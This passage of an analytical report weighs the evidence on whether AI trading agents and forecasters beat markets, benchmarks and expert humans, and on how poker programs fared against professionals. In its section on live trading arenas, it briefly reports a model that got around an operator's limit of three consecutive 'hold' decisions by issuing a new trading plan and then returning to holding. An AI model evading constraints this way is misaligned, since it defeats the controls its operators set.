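|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
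| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| All 56 stocks in equal amounts | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |

Every model lost less than the S&P 500 fund in 2022, though not necessarily through skill. The agents had only 44% of their money in stocks on average that year, and most also avoided growth companies, which fell furthest. Their timing in 2020 was poor. They had 69% in stocks when the market peaked in February but 14% when it hit bottom in March. By the end of June, when most of the recovery was over, they still had only 42% in stocks.

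The trend-following rule, which uses moving averages of past prices, made more than every agent in 2020 and 2026. This comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because the rule was the best of five simple rules in those years. But the agents often beat an ordinary simple rule. In 2026, five of the six models made more than the other four rules' average of 0.4%, and in 2022, five models did better than the trend-following rule.

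### No sign of stock-picking skill

None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, market and style exposure made up 78% of the return, measured by adding the absolute values of its components.

A single run is a weak test because its alpha has a standard error of about 7.2% a year. An agent would need a true alpha of about 20% a year to have an 80% chance of passing. The average over all the runs is much better evidence, and it suggests that any positive alpha is small. But Wang's interval treats the 18 combinations of model and period as independent, although they cover only three markets, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

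The runs contain 9,101 buying and selling decisions, which allow a test that depends less on the overall market. Wang ranked each run's decisions against the random same-sector swaps described earlier. An agent without skill should average the 50th percentile, and these agents averaged the 54th. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be about three percentile points, so 54 is close to what chance would give.

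The agents' sales didn't help either. Twenty trading days after a decision, the stocks they bought had beaten the S&P 500 fund by 1.01% and the stocks they sold by 0.94%. Both groups did well because Wang's list contains companies that are large today, another case of survivorship bias.

The large differences in results between random seeds, described earlier, also make the models hard to rank. Three of the six models were run with only one seed per period, so the order of the models in the table means very little.

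The agents were much better at following instructions. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to hold at least 30% cash in uncertain or risky markets, it cut its share in stocks by 30 percentage points in all six comparisons. The portfolio's largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 percentage points. None of the rules Wang tried improved the model's choice of stocks.

### News from the future

The news rule described earlier seemed to earn 0.32% per trade only because the backtest matched headlines to prices by date. Nearly all the false profit came from 178 headlines published after the market closed. Trades on those headlines seemed to earn 1.03% each when matched by date, but lost 0.083% each when made at an available price.

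Seeing the evening's headlines early didn't help Wang's agents, because they still traded at the next morning's price, which already reflected the news. Their returns were 1.4 points lower than with correctly timed news, a difference well within the range of chance. Early news mostly creates false profits when the test also makes a second error and lets the agent trade at the old price.

The agents did about as well without headlines as with them. In 18 pairs of runs, removing the headlines changed the return by −0.3 points (95% interval −3.4 to 2.7). Giving each stock another company's headlines changed it by −2.2 points (−5.3 to 1.1). The five models that traded regularly did favor companies with good headlines, but those headlines had almost no relation to the following week's returns.

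A test for leaked future information can miss leaks. Wang's test takes an agent's recorded run and replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, future information has leaked. When Wang planted leaks on purpose, the test missed three of the four kinds in every 2026 run, because the agent never traded on the chosen days. After Wang chose trading days instead, the test caught all 48 planted leaks.

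### What the models remember

Some models have memorized past prices well. GPT-5.6 Luna's guesses about how stocks moved in 2022 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that includes zero.

GPT-5.6 Luna's memory of 2020 and 2022 didn't seem to help it trade. With real names and dates, its average return in 2020 rose from 0.9% to 14.4%, but its average loss in 2022 grew from 3.7% to 9.7%. It held more stocks in both years, whereas a model using its memory of 2022 would have held fewer that year.

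An agent's memory of its training data may not always be harmless. Wang cites another study, *Profit Mirage*, in which agents' returns disappeared when they were tested outside the period their training data covered. An agent could also use its memory more effectively if prompted about specific companies or events.

### An 85% return on Chinese stocks

The most impressive return comes from *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Tsinghua University and the AI company Stepfun. They let ten models trade shares of the 300 large Chinese companies in the CSI 300 index from January 2024 to April 2026. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are stronger than those in Wang's test.

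Zhu and colleagues hid the company names and dates and gave the models only price and volume data. To check that this worked, they asked ten models to identify the stock and date from what an agent would see. The best model got both right only 1.5% of the time, even with five guesses at the stock and a margin of seven trading days either side of the date.

Hiding the company names changed how the models explained their trades. Stepfun's own model, Step-3.5-Flash, bought the drinks company Kweichow Moutai when it could see the names, partly because it was the "liquor leader", a fact that wasn't in the data. With the names hidden, it wrote only about price patterns. In shorter tests with the same tools, its median return was −2.1% with names and −1.8% without them, so here too, remembered facts affected the reasoning more than the profit.

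In the main result, five of the ten models beat the index. To explain the returns, Zhu and colleagues first estimated how much of each day's returns across the 300 companies was associated with nine style characteristics, such as momentum and volatility. They then used each agent's holdings to calculate what it had earned from these styles and from the general rise in prices. The remainder is its return from choosing individual stocks.

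| | Total return | From the general market | From styles | From choosing stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 |
| CSI 300 index | +36.9% | | | |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | +29.5 | +17.5 | −13.7 |
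| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | +39.5 | +27.5 | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

The parts don't add up to the total return, apparently because they leave out compounding. They are also averages over several runs, while the total comes from the median run. For GPT-5.5, compounding explains only some of the gap, so at least one of its runs probably went much worse than the median.

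Qwen made its money from a rising market and from investment styles that did well, and its stock choices added nothing. The investment writer Joachim Klement discusses these results in *AI cannot pick stocks* (2026). That title is a little too strong, because a result of −0.7 points over 27 months is compatible with some skill as well as with none. All ten models gained from their styles, including the one that lost 24%, so although choosing styles that go on to do well could also be a skill, these gains don't distinguish a good agent from a bad one.

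The results at the bottom of the table are harder to explain by chance. The four worst models also traded the most, turning over their portfolios 73 to 101 times a year. The test charged 0.05% for buying and 0.15% for selling, so that much trading would cost at least 7% to 10% a year, which may explain part of their losses.

Luck could also explain Qwen's lead over the index. The reported information ratio, which is the annual Sharpe ratio of that lead, is 0.48. Over 2.3 years, this puts the lead about 0.7 standard errors above zero, while the best of ten independent agents with no skill would lead by about 1.5 standard errors on average. Luck could explain the lead even if the ratio were twice as high.

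Zhu and colleagues also tested 18 statistical models trained on price data up to 2022. The best returned 86.6%, slightly more than Qwen, and its largest fall from a peak was 7.4%, compared with Qwen's 24.5%. But picking the best of 18 leaves even more room for luck. Counting how many models beat the index is a fairer comparison. Six of the eight statistical models in the main results did, compared with five of the ten language models.

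Qwen models have finished first in three contests: Alpha Arena's first season, HKU's currency contest and this one. Five model families took part in all three. If every entrant had an equal chance, one family would win all three less than 1% of the time. This is the best hint of lasting skill in these results, but we noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, Grok won Alpha Arena's season 1.5, and one passage in HKU's release credits Kimi, not Qwen, with the top return.

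Risk-taking could also explain Qwen's first-place finish. Nof1 found that Qwen consistently made the largest bets of the six models in the first season. Even without skill, a trader who makes large bets will finish first or last more often than a cautious one.

### JPMorgan's two-decade backtest

The most favourable result from a large bank came in July 2026. EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation* describes eight agents that JPMorgan strategists built using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each agent decided which economic conditions the market was in, such as high inflation with weak growth, and divided its money among assets accordingly.

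In historical simulations, all eight of JPMorgan's AI agents beat both the bank's rule-based model and a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026). Cezara's *AI Portfolio Management Agents Beat the 60/40 Portfolio* (2026) reports a lead over the 60/40 portfolio of 0.7 percentage points a year over two decades, with lower volatility.

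This test covers twenty years, much longer than any live contest. The agents beat two sensible baselines, and their lower volatility means they probably didn't earn more just by taking more risk.

A lead of 0.7 points is still small. It would be significant after 20 years only if the yearly gap between the agent's return and the 60/40 portfolio's varied by less than about 1.6 points. For an agent that moves money in and out of shares, the gap would normally vary more than that. The eight agents' results are also far from independent, because the agents were built on models from two companies and tested on the same history.

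Look-ahead is a more serious problem because the models' training data describe the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 crash in detail. Unless JPMorgan hid the dates well, an agent could have recognised these periods and known when to avoid shares. Hiding dates is difficult in this kind of test because the economic figures can reveal the year. GPT-5.6 Luna did not use its memory in Wang's test, but this is only partly reassuring, since the timing of a famous crash is easier to recall than the movement of one company's shares.

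The strategists warned that historical simulations like theirs don't prove that AI can consistently beat markets, and said they were "wary to hand off asset allocation decision-making to an agent". A live test of the same eight agents would remove the look-ahead problem, but confirming a lead of this size could take decades.

### What live arenas can show

Live arenas reveal more about how agents behave than how skilled they are. Nof1 found that several models misread price data listed from newest to oldest, even though the instructions explained the order. One trial limited a model to three consecutive "hold" decisions. The model got around the limit by issuing a new trading plan, then went back to holding. Such failures can show up within days, and they matter to anyone who plans to give an agent money.

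Arenas also charge real trading costs and can't leak future data to the agents. Their main weakness is that most are too short. A six-week contest such as HKU's has 80% power to detect skill only if the trader's Sharpe ratio is about 8 or more, which hardly any trader achieves. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, 2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, which is designed to run indefinitely and compares agent designs as well as models. After several years, it could provide useful evidence about large differences in skill if the agents stay the same for that long, but developers usually replace their models much sooner.

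Testing agents on narrower predictions can give an answer faster than measuring their profits. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha tests whether ten models can predict the direction of company earnings estimates. ThinkAdvisor reports that ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, the best result so far. To judge that score, we would need to know how often the more common direction occurred. If it occurred at least 68% of the time, always guessing that direction would have done at least as well as ChatGPT.

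### Stronger models and private strategies

None of these tests included the strongest models available in December 2026. Wang's agents were small or mid-size models that traded about once a week, with no tools and no information that other investors lacked. They traded only shares of very large companies, whose prices react quickly to news. In 2026, share prices at ten of these companies moved by about 0.4% in the first hour after important earnings news, and Wang found no measurable profit from trading after that hour. A faster agent might catch some of that movement, although a short sample of minute-by-minute prices showed no gain from trading sooner.

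Agents might also do better inside an investment firm. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, argues that arena agents lack private research and trade at worse prices than a hedge fund would get. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, says that models need a sophisticated system around them to have any chance of profit. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in the claim because Nof1's business is a system for building trading agents. If an agent succeeds with a firm's private data, the right baseline is a simple rule that uses the same data.

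Public results may also leave out the best agents, which would be the reverse of survivorship bias. The investor Alexander Izydorczyk, also quoted by ThinkAdvisor, says that no AI trading bot he tracks has shown a lasting edge, but he expects anyone who finds a working strategy to keep it secret. This possibility is a good reason not to rule out that an AI agent can beat the market, but it is not evidence that any particular agent does.

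## Do AI forecasters beat the market price and the best humans?

Forecasting tests can give an answer sooner than trading contests, because one round may cover hundreds of separate events. On these tests, AI forecasters have improved greatly since 2024, and the best now score about as well as strong human forecasters. But most AI systems on the best-known leaderboard do worse than market prices they could have copied, and the tests against experts are too small to show who is ahead.

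### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the regularly updated test mentioned earlier. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public data, such as whether a company's share price will be higher on a certain date than it is now. The other half are market questions, from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One example is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters see the market's price for each market question, but it is ten days old by the time their forecasts are due.

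Systems that join at different times answer different questions, so raw Brier scores would favour whoever got the easy ones. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, traced the steps through the benchmark's public code and data (the author's name is a pseudonym). For each market question, the program subtracts the market's own squared error on the day the forecasts were due:

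adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

A negative result means that the forecaster beat the market. The program then adds back C, the market's average error over the whole pool of questions, and converts the sum to the Brier Index, on which higher scores are better:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

ForecastBench's human baseline comes from a single round in July 2024, in which 39 superforecasters made forecasts. ForecastBench uses their median forecast on each question. On the 57 market questions that have since resolved, the median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. Adding C, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, gives 0.0596, so their index was 100 × (1 − √0.0596) ≈ 75.6.

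The overall score is the plain average of the market and dataset scores, so those 57 market questions count for as much as the superforecasters' 521 resolved dataset questions. This makes the overall human score less certain than you would expect from the total number of questions.

### The parity finding

In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* prompted the Forecasting Research Institute to publish its own comparison, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

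The one-sided p-value against equal accuracy was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems, and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind system. Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters when only market questions were counted. On dataset questions, AI had caught up with the superforecasters by May, and 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that leaves out market questions.

A p-value of 0.41 doesn't show that the two are equal. Showing that would take an equivalence test. Dominus gives intervals for the market questions, which we can use to estimate how large a gap might remain undetected. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173, each with a standard error of about 0.009. Cassi's lead of 0.005 has a standard error of about 0.012, so its 95% interval runs from 0.029 in Cassi's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favour.

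That is a wide range. On the market questions from the 2024 round, *AIA Forecaster* reports a gap of 0.030 between superforecasters and the general public. A comparison this imprecise would fail to detect a gap of that size about a third of the time.

The institute lists similar caveats, noting that the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, that the statistical link to newer questions becomes less reliable with time, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. No results from that round appear to be public as of early December 2026, so every claim of parity on ForecastBench still depends on forecasts from July 2024.

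### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells forecasts made by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compared constantly improving machines with old forecasts from people who worked mostly alone and rarely updated them. Research on superforecasters has found that teams do better than individuals. According to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, also from Good Judgment, about eight people forecast each question in 2024, while even a basic client job uses 16 or more. Developers have also had two years to study the format of the dataset questions, which was new to the superforecasters.

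The difficulty adjustment compares each forecaster with the market of the time, so the age of the forecasts matters less. The comparison is still unfair to the AI systems if markets have become more accurate since 2024, because beating them is now harder, and unfair to the superforecasters if markets have become less accurate. We need new human forecasts to find out which.

The point about teams is stronger, because a team that shares its research is harder to beat than the median of people working alone. But that median is harder to beat than a typical individual. A reader of an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute complained that it compared a single model with a crowd of superforecasters. The complaint applies less to Cassi, which also combines several forecasts. The human score on ForecastBench is best read as a baseline between a single expert and an expert team.

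The human and AI questions also don't overlap at all, which could bias the comparison. Dominus found that forecasters tend to do better against the market when the market is uncertain, so a set with more uncertain questions could make whoever answered it look better. The superforecasters' questions did not have this advantage, since reweighting them to match the whole pool changed the adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

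The published index is easy to misread. In April, Good Judgment correctly reported that superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August they trailed Cassi by 75.6 to 76.6. The superforecasters' index fell even though their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed, because the constant C rose by 37% as harder questions were added to the pool. That lowered the index for everyone. The superforecasters lost the lead because a new Cassi system, dated 10 May, passed them on 29 June.

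Percentage gaps have the same weakness. Good Judgment wrote in April that the best AI's error was about 50% larger than the superforecasters' (0.059 compared with 0.039). With August's value of C, the same two forecasters would have had errors of about 0.080 and 0.060, a gap of 33%. The difference is 0.020 either way, so it is the better number to quote.

### What does copying the price score?

Good Judgment also objects that some systems may just copy the market. It cites the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. The model gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions. A good score from copying is little evidence that a model could forecast events that have no market.

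Dominus calculated what a pure copier would score. The ten-day-old prices that forecasters see have a Brier score 0.0076 worse than the prices on the due date, so repeating them gives an index of

100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 70.93

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price shown | 70.93 |
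| Repeating the price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The benchmark's own models gained about 16 points from seeing the market price, but they would have scored higher by just repeating it. About 75% of leaderboard entries (204 of 273) scored no higher than 70.93. The superforecasters also saw the price, and some mentioned it in their explanations.

For the strongest systems, 72.26 is probably the fairer comparison, because most of them can use outside tools and may be able to look up the latest price just before they submit. Cassi still scores more than four points above 72.26.

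Dominus then tested the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. With the false discovery rate held to 5%, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better.

The adjusted score measures the 442 entries against the market price on the due date, although Dominus describes them as losing to the older price they were shown. A system that copied the older price perfectly would still be 0.0076 behind, which could count as significantly worse over a few thousand questions. Some of the 442 may therefore have copied an old price rather than forecast badly. This problem doesn't affect the finding that nobody clearly beat the market.

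Two forecasters, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017), beat the market on an ordinary significance test with no correction for multiple comparisons. About 90 entries were not significantly worse than the market. If none of those were truly better than the market, we would expect about two to pass the test by luck.

Dominus argues that we can still read these two results without a correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters weeks before the analysis. A correction compensates for the freedom to choose among hundreds of results after seeing them, which naming a forecaster in advance removes.

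That argument works for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's expert baseline from the start. It is weaker for Cassi. The institute named Cassi because it topped the leaderboard, and Dominus tested it on many of the same questions that had put it there, so Cassi had already been selected for doing well on them. A p-value of 0.004 remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for at most 12 contenders, and the leaderboard has 273 entries. Questions that resolve after July 2026 would test more cleanly whether Cassi beats the market.

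### Can AI improve on the price?

One AI system has significantly beaten a baseline that uses no language model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecaster that updates a summary after every search, listing its probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The final forecast combines five separate attempts. Murphy tested it on 200 market and 200 dataset questions from two past ForecastBench rounds. The baseline repeated the price on market questions and used historical frequencies on dataset questions.

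| | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's Brier Index | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |
| Murphy's system | +2.3 | +4.5 | +3.4 |
| Grok 4.20 (one round) | −1.9 | +4.7 | +1.4 |
| An earlier Cassi system | +0.5 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| Foresight-32B (one round) | −0.6 | −2.3 | −1.5 |

Only three of these differences were significant: the gains of Murphy's system overall and on dataset questions, and Grok's gain on dataset questions. The overall gain has a p-value below 0.01, so it would remain significant after a correction for comparing four systems.

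Most of the gain came from dataset questions, where the baseline was only a base rate. On market questions, where the baseline was the price, the 2.3-point lead was not significant and came entirely from one of the two rounds (5.1 points, versus −0.1 in the other). Murphy's result is good evidence that an AI system can beat simple statistics, but weak evidence that it can beat a market.

Even the overall p-value may be too small. Many dataset questions resolve three times, after 7, 30 and 90 days, so the 400 questions produced 791 outcomes. The test treats these outcomes as independent, although a share price that is up after 30 days is more likely to be up after 90. Murphy also used past questions, and an audit found later information in 1.5% of the search results that the system kept.

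Newer models have matched the market on a small set of questions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to make forecasts as of 1 July 2026. The models could search news archives and a screened version of the web, but not prediction-market sites, so good scores probably did not come from copying market prices. On 54 questions with a Polymarket price, the leading agents matched the market and the best three scored slightly higher. If the paired differences have the standard deviation of 0.15 used earlier, 54 questions give 80% power only to detect a gap of 0.057 or more, so a slight lead is very weak evidence that an agent is better than the market.

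A forecaster that scores worse than the market can still improve the market's forecasts when the two are combined. Suppose two events both happen. The market gave them 60% and 90%, while an AI gave them 90% and 60%. Each has a Brier score of 0.085 (lower is better), but the average of their forecasts, 75% on both events, scores 0.0625. *AIA Forecaster* reports this effect on 1,610 forecasts about 322 actively traded markets. The AI system scored 0.1258, worse than the market's 0.1106, but a combination of the two scored better than either.

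*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, examined 25 ForecastBench rounds. It found that leading models added almost no information to the price, and that larger models did not add more. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round that included them. These results may be compatible with those of *AIA Forecaster*, which describes a system built around extensive news searches. A model without such a system may have little to add to what traders know.

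Markets are especially well informed about the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted these decisions since November 2024. The AI matched the market, apparently because it relied on market prices, as its explanations cited Polymarket and a tool that turns futures prices into probabilities. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

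Good Judgment says that superforecasters beat the market on Federal Reserve rate decisions. In its example from September 2025, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s, and the cut came. But the Federal Reserve holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covers about 14 decisions. Compared with a market at 92%, a forecast of 100% improves the Brier score by 0.006 if the cut happens and worsens it by 0.154 if it doesn't. A forecaster would have to be right 24 times for every miss to break even, and 14 decisions are too few to show whether anyone is that reliable.

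### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus has run the fairest comparisons so far, because people and AI systems answer the same questions about events that haven't happened yet. Each season, a team of professional forecasters answers about 100 questions taken from a larger tournament for bots. Metaculus chooses the professionals for their past accuracy and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

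The organisers rank all the bots on the questions that the professionals don't answer, and the top ten form the bot team. If they ranked the bots on the shared questions instead, some would make the team through luck on those questions, and the team's score would be too high. On a yes-or-no question, the team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities.

The professionals' forecasts stay hidden until the end so bots can't copy them the way some models copy market prices. The professionals have three days for each question and can discuss it with each other. The bots answer in the last 90 minutes of that period, which may give them slightly fresher news.

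For each question, the score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the outcome that occurred:

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability/professional team's probability)

If the bots gave that outcome 60% and the professionals gave it 66%, the bots score −9.5. A positive average would mean the bots were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
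| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The spring figures come from *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest result, a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. The summer interval in the table is estimated from that p-value.

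The professionals beat the bots in all six seasons, but their last two leads were tiny. The bots' score rose by 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, about four times the standard error of the change, so the improvement is real. In July 2026, two months before Wilson published the spring results, Good Judgment wrote that the professionals had won every Metaculus contest by a large margin.

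The bots' forecasts have also become more like the professionals', so luck has less effect on the gap between the teams' scores. The standard deviation of the scores on individual questions fell from about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 18 by spring 2026.

Even so, a season is much too short to settle which team is better now. The spring interval extends 3.62 points on either side of the average, which is 1.98 standard errors for a sample of 99 questions. The standard error is therefore about 1.8, and multiplying it by √99 gives the standard deviation of 18. By the formula used earlier, detecting a true gap of 1.25 points with 80% power takes

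n = 7.85 × 18.2²/1.25² ≈ 1,650 questions

With 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take more than five years. If the true gap were only 0.26 points, it would take about 38,000 questions.

Ninety-nine questions are enough to detect a gap of about five points, which is like assigning the right outcome a probability of 63% instead of 60% on every question. If Metaculus had decided beforehand that five points was the largest gap that doesn't matter, the spring result would have been evidence that the teams were equivalent. The summer result, with its wider interval, would have narrowly failed that test.

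The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each question were a coin toss. This doesn't show that the professionals were more accurate, because a slightly overconfident team wins most questions by a little and loses a few by a lot, as in the interest-rate example. Many of the bots' wins were larger than the professionals', and each side's winning margins added up to nearly the same total.

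### Earlier claims from backtests

People have claimed since 2024 that AI can match or beat the best human forecasters, mostly based on tests on past events. In an early test, Phan and colleagues ran a bot on 177 Metaculus questions and reported a Brier score of 0.0934, compared with 0.0952 for the site's human crowd. The bot led by 0.0018, but with a standard deviation of 0.15, a test of that size has 80% power only for gaps of 0.032 or more.

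The bot was ahead only because the researchers had recalibrated its forecasts. Before that, its score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's. They used Platt scaling, which can correct forecasts that are too close to 50%. For example, multiplying the logarithm of the odds by 1.5 turns a forecast of 70% into 78%. The researchers didn't recalibrate the crowd's forecasts, although the combined forecasts of many people are often too close to 50% as well. A fair test would have applied the same correction to both or to neither.

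The bot may also have had access to information from after a question's date. It searched the web for articles published before that date, but search engines often get dates wrong, and a website may update an old article after the event. When another researcher tried the bot on different questions, its apparent lead disappeared.

The 2025 report *AIA Forecaster*, from the investment firm Bridgewater, used more careful methods. Its system scored 0.1076 on 498 questions from the 2024 superforecaster round, compared with 0.1110 for the superforecasters. If the standard deviation was again 0.15, confirming a lead that small would take about 15,000 questions. The test shows only that the two were statistically indistinguishable, although the report describes the system as equal to superforecasters.

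The researchers checked for look-ahead and estimated that 1.65% of search results leaked information from after the forecast date. If leaks were independent, a forecast that used 20 results would have a 28% chance of including at least one leak. The researchers say that further checks, such as removing every suspicious result, confirmed their findings. They also ran a live test, but its 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the market forecast better.

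*AIA Forecaster* also shows how weak the earlier AI forecasters were. The best model in the original ForecastBench results had a Brier score of 0.109 on market questions. The market price in its prompt scored 0.096, so the model made the forecast worse. The Metaculus results since spring 2026 are better evidence on newer systems, so these older tests are useful mainly as a record of how claims can go wrong.

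### Chance, the price, experts and teams

AI forecasters beat chance when they can search for information. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the five leading models scored 57 to 58 on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50. The best model's squared error was about 31% lower than the constant forecast's, a lead of roughly five standard errors over 287 questions. Without search, no model scored above 55. Even with search, the agents did worse on average than a constant 50% on about a quarter of the questions, often because they gave more weight to unofficial reports than to newer official statements or followed a public consensus that was wrong.

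No AI system has clearly beaten the crowd price. Cassi has the best case, but its lead comes from the same leaderboard that brought it to attention. Most other systems would have scored better on market questions by copying the latest price. Questions without a market have no price to copy, so an AI forecaster may be worth more there than its record against prices suggests.

The best bots are now competitive with individual experts. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Metaculus professionals ranked above every bot, but in summer only four did. These rankings are noisy. In spring, the top professional averaged 25.3 points (interval 18.9 to 31.7) on a score that compares all the contestants, and the top bot averaged 20.5 (interval 14.4 to 26.5). The summer tournament also had 274 bots and only ten professionals, so the highest-ranked bots benefited more from luck. Some bots are probably as accurate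 as some professionals, but nobody has shown that any bot is better than the best professionals.

De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reached a similar view after arguing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he compares the bots' recent successes to exhibition matches. He notes that top forecasters now use AI in their research. The human baseline in 2026 is therefore partly AI-assisted, so tying it is a stronger result for the bots than tying unaided people would be.

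No bot team has beaten an expert team over a season of shared live questions. The two most recent results are compatible with a small lead for either side. They also apply only to the team Metaculus assembles, whose forecast is the median of ten people's forecasts. Good Judgment's larger teams, which include people assigned to challenge the forecast, have not yet faced the bots in a public test.

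## Do AI agents beat strong opponents at games of chance and hidden information?

Specialised poker programs have beaten professional players since 2016. Language models can play poker without special training, but they still lose to the best specialised programs, and the main tests of 2026 had no human players. Researchers have dealt with luck most successfully in poker, because the rules give the exact odds of every card. Traders can't use the same methods because nobody knows the odds of tomorrow's news.

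### The matches against professionals

Most of these matches used heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player has two private cards, up to five shared cards appear face up, and players can bet any amount up to all their chips.

In 2015, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands of poker against four professionals over 13 days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a large margin given that a strong professional typically wins about 5 (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026, *GTO Wizard Benchmark*). Yet the result was only borderline statistically significant (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018, *AIVAT*).

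| Program | Hands | Result per 100 hands, in big blinds | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 80,000 | Lost more than 9 | Borderline |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 44,852 | Won 48.6 after adjusting for luck | 24 standard errors |
| Libratus, 2017 | 120,000 | Won 14.7 | Significant at the 99.98% level |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 10,000 | Won 4.8 after adjusting for luck | 1.9 standard errors |

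DeepStack played 33 professional poker players from 17 countries. Measured in chips, it won 49.2 ± 22.0 big blinds per 100 hands (95% interval). Adjusting for luck changed the estimate to 48.6 ± 4.0. Reaching that precision from chip counts alone would have taken about 30 times as many hands (the paper's headline figure is 44).

The adjustment made an even bigger difference to the results of individual players. Dmitry Lesnoy finished about 9 big blinds per 100 hands ahead of DeepStack, but after the adjustment DeepStack was ahead by 41 ± 14. DeepStack's adjusted results were ahead of all eleven players who completed their 3,000 hands, and significantly ahead of ten.

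Over 20 days, Libratus played four specialists in the two-player game. The reported significance of the result implies a standard error of about 4 big blinds per 100 hands, twice DeepStack's, even though Libratus played nearly three times as many hands. The organisers used simpler methods to reduce the effect of luck.

Pluribus played against five people at a time at six-seat tables. Its unadjusted result was a loss of 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands (standard error 8.8), and its adjusted result was a win of 4.8 (standard error 2.5). The adjusted win is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test (p = 0.03) but narrowly misses significance in a two-sided test, so it is weaker evidence than DeepStack's or Libratus's win.

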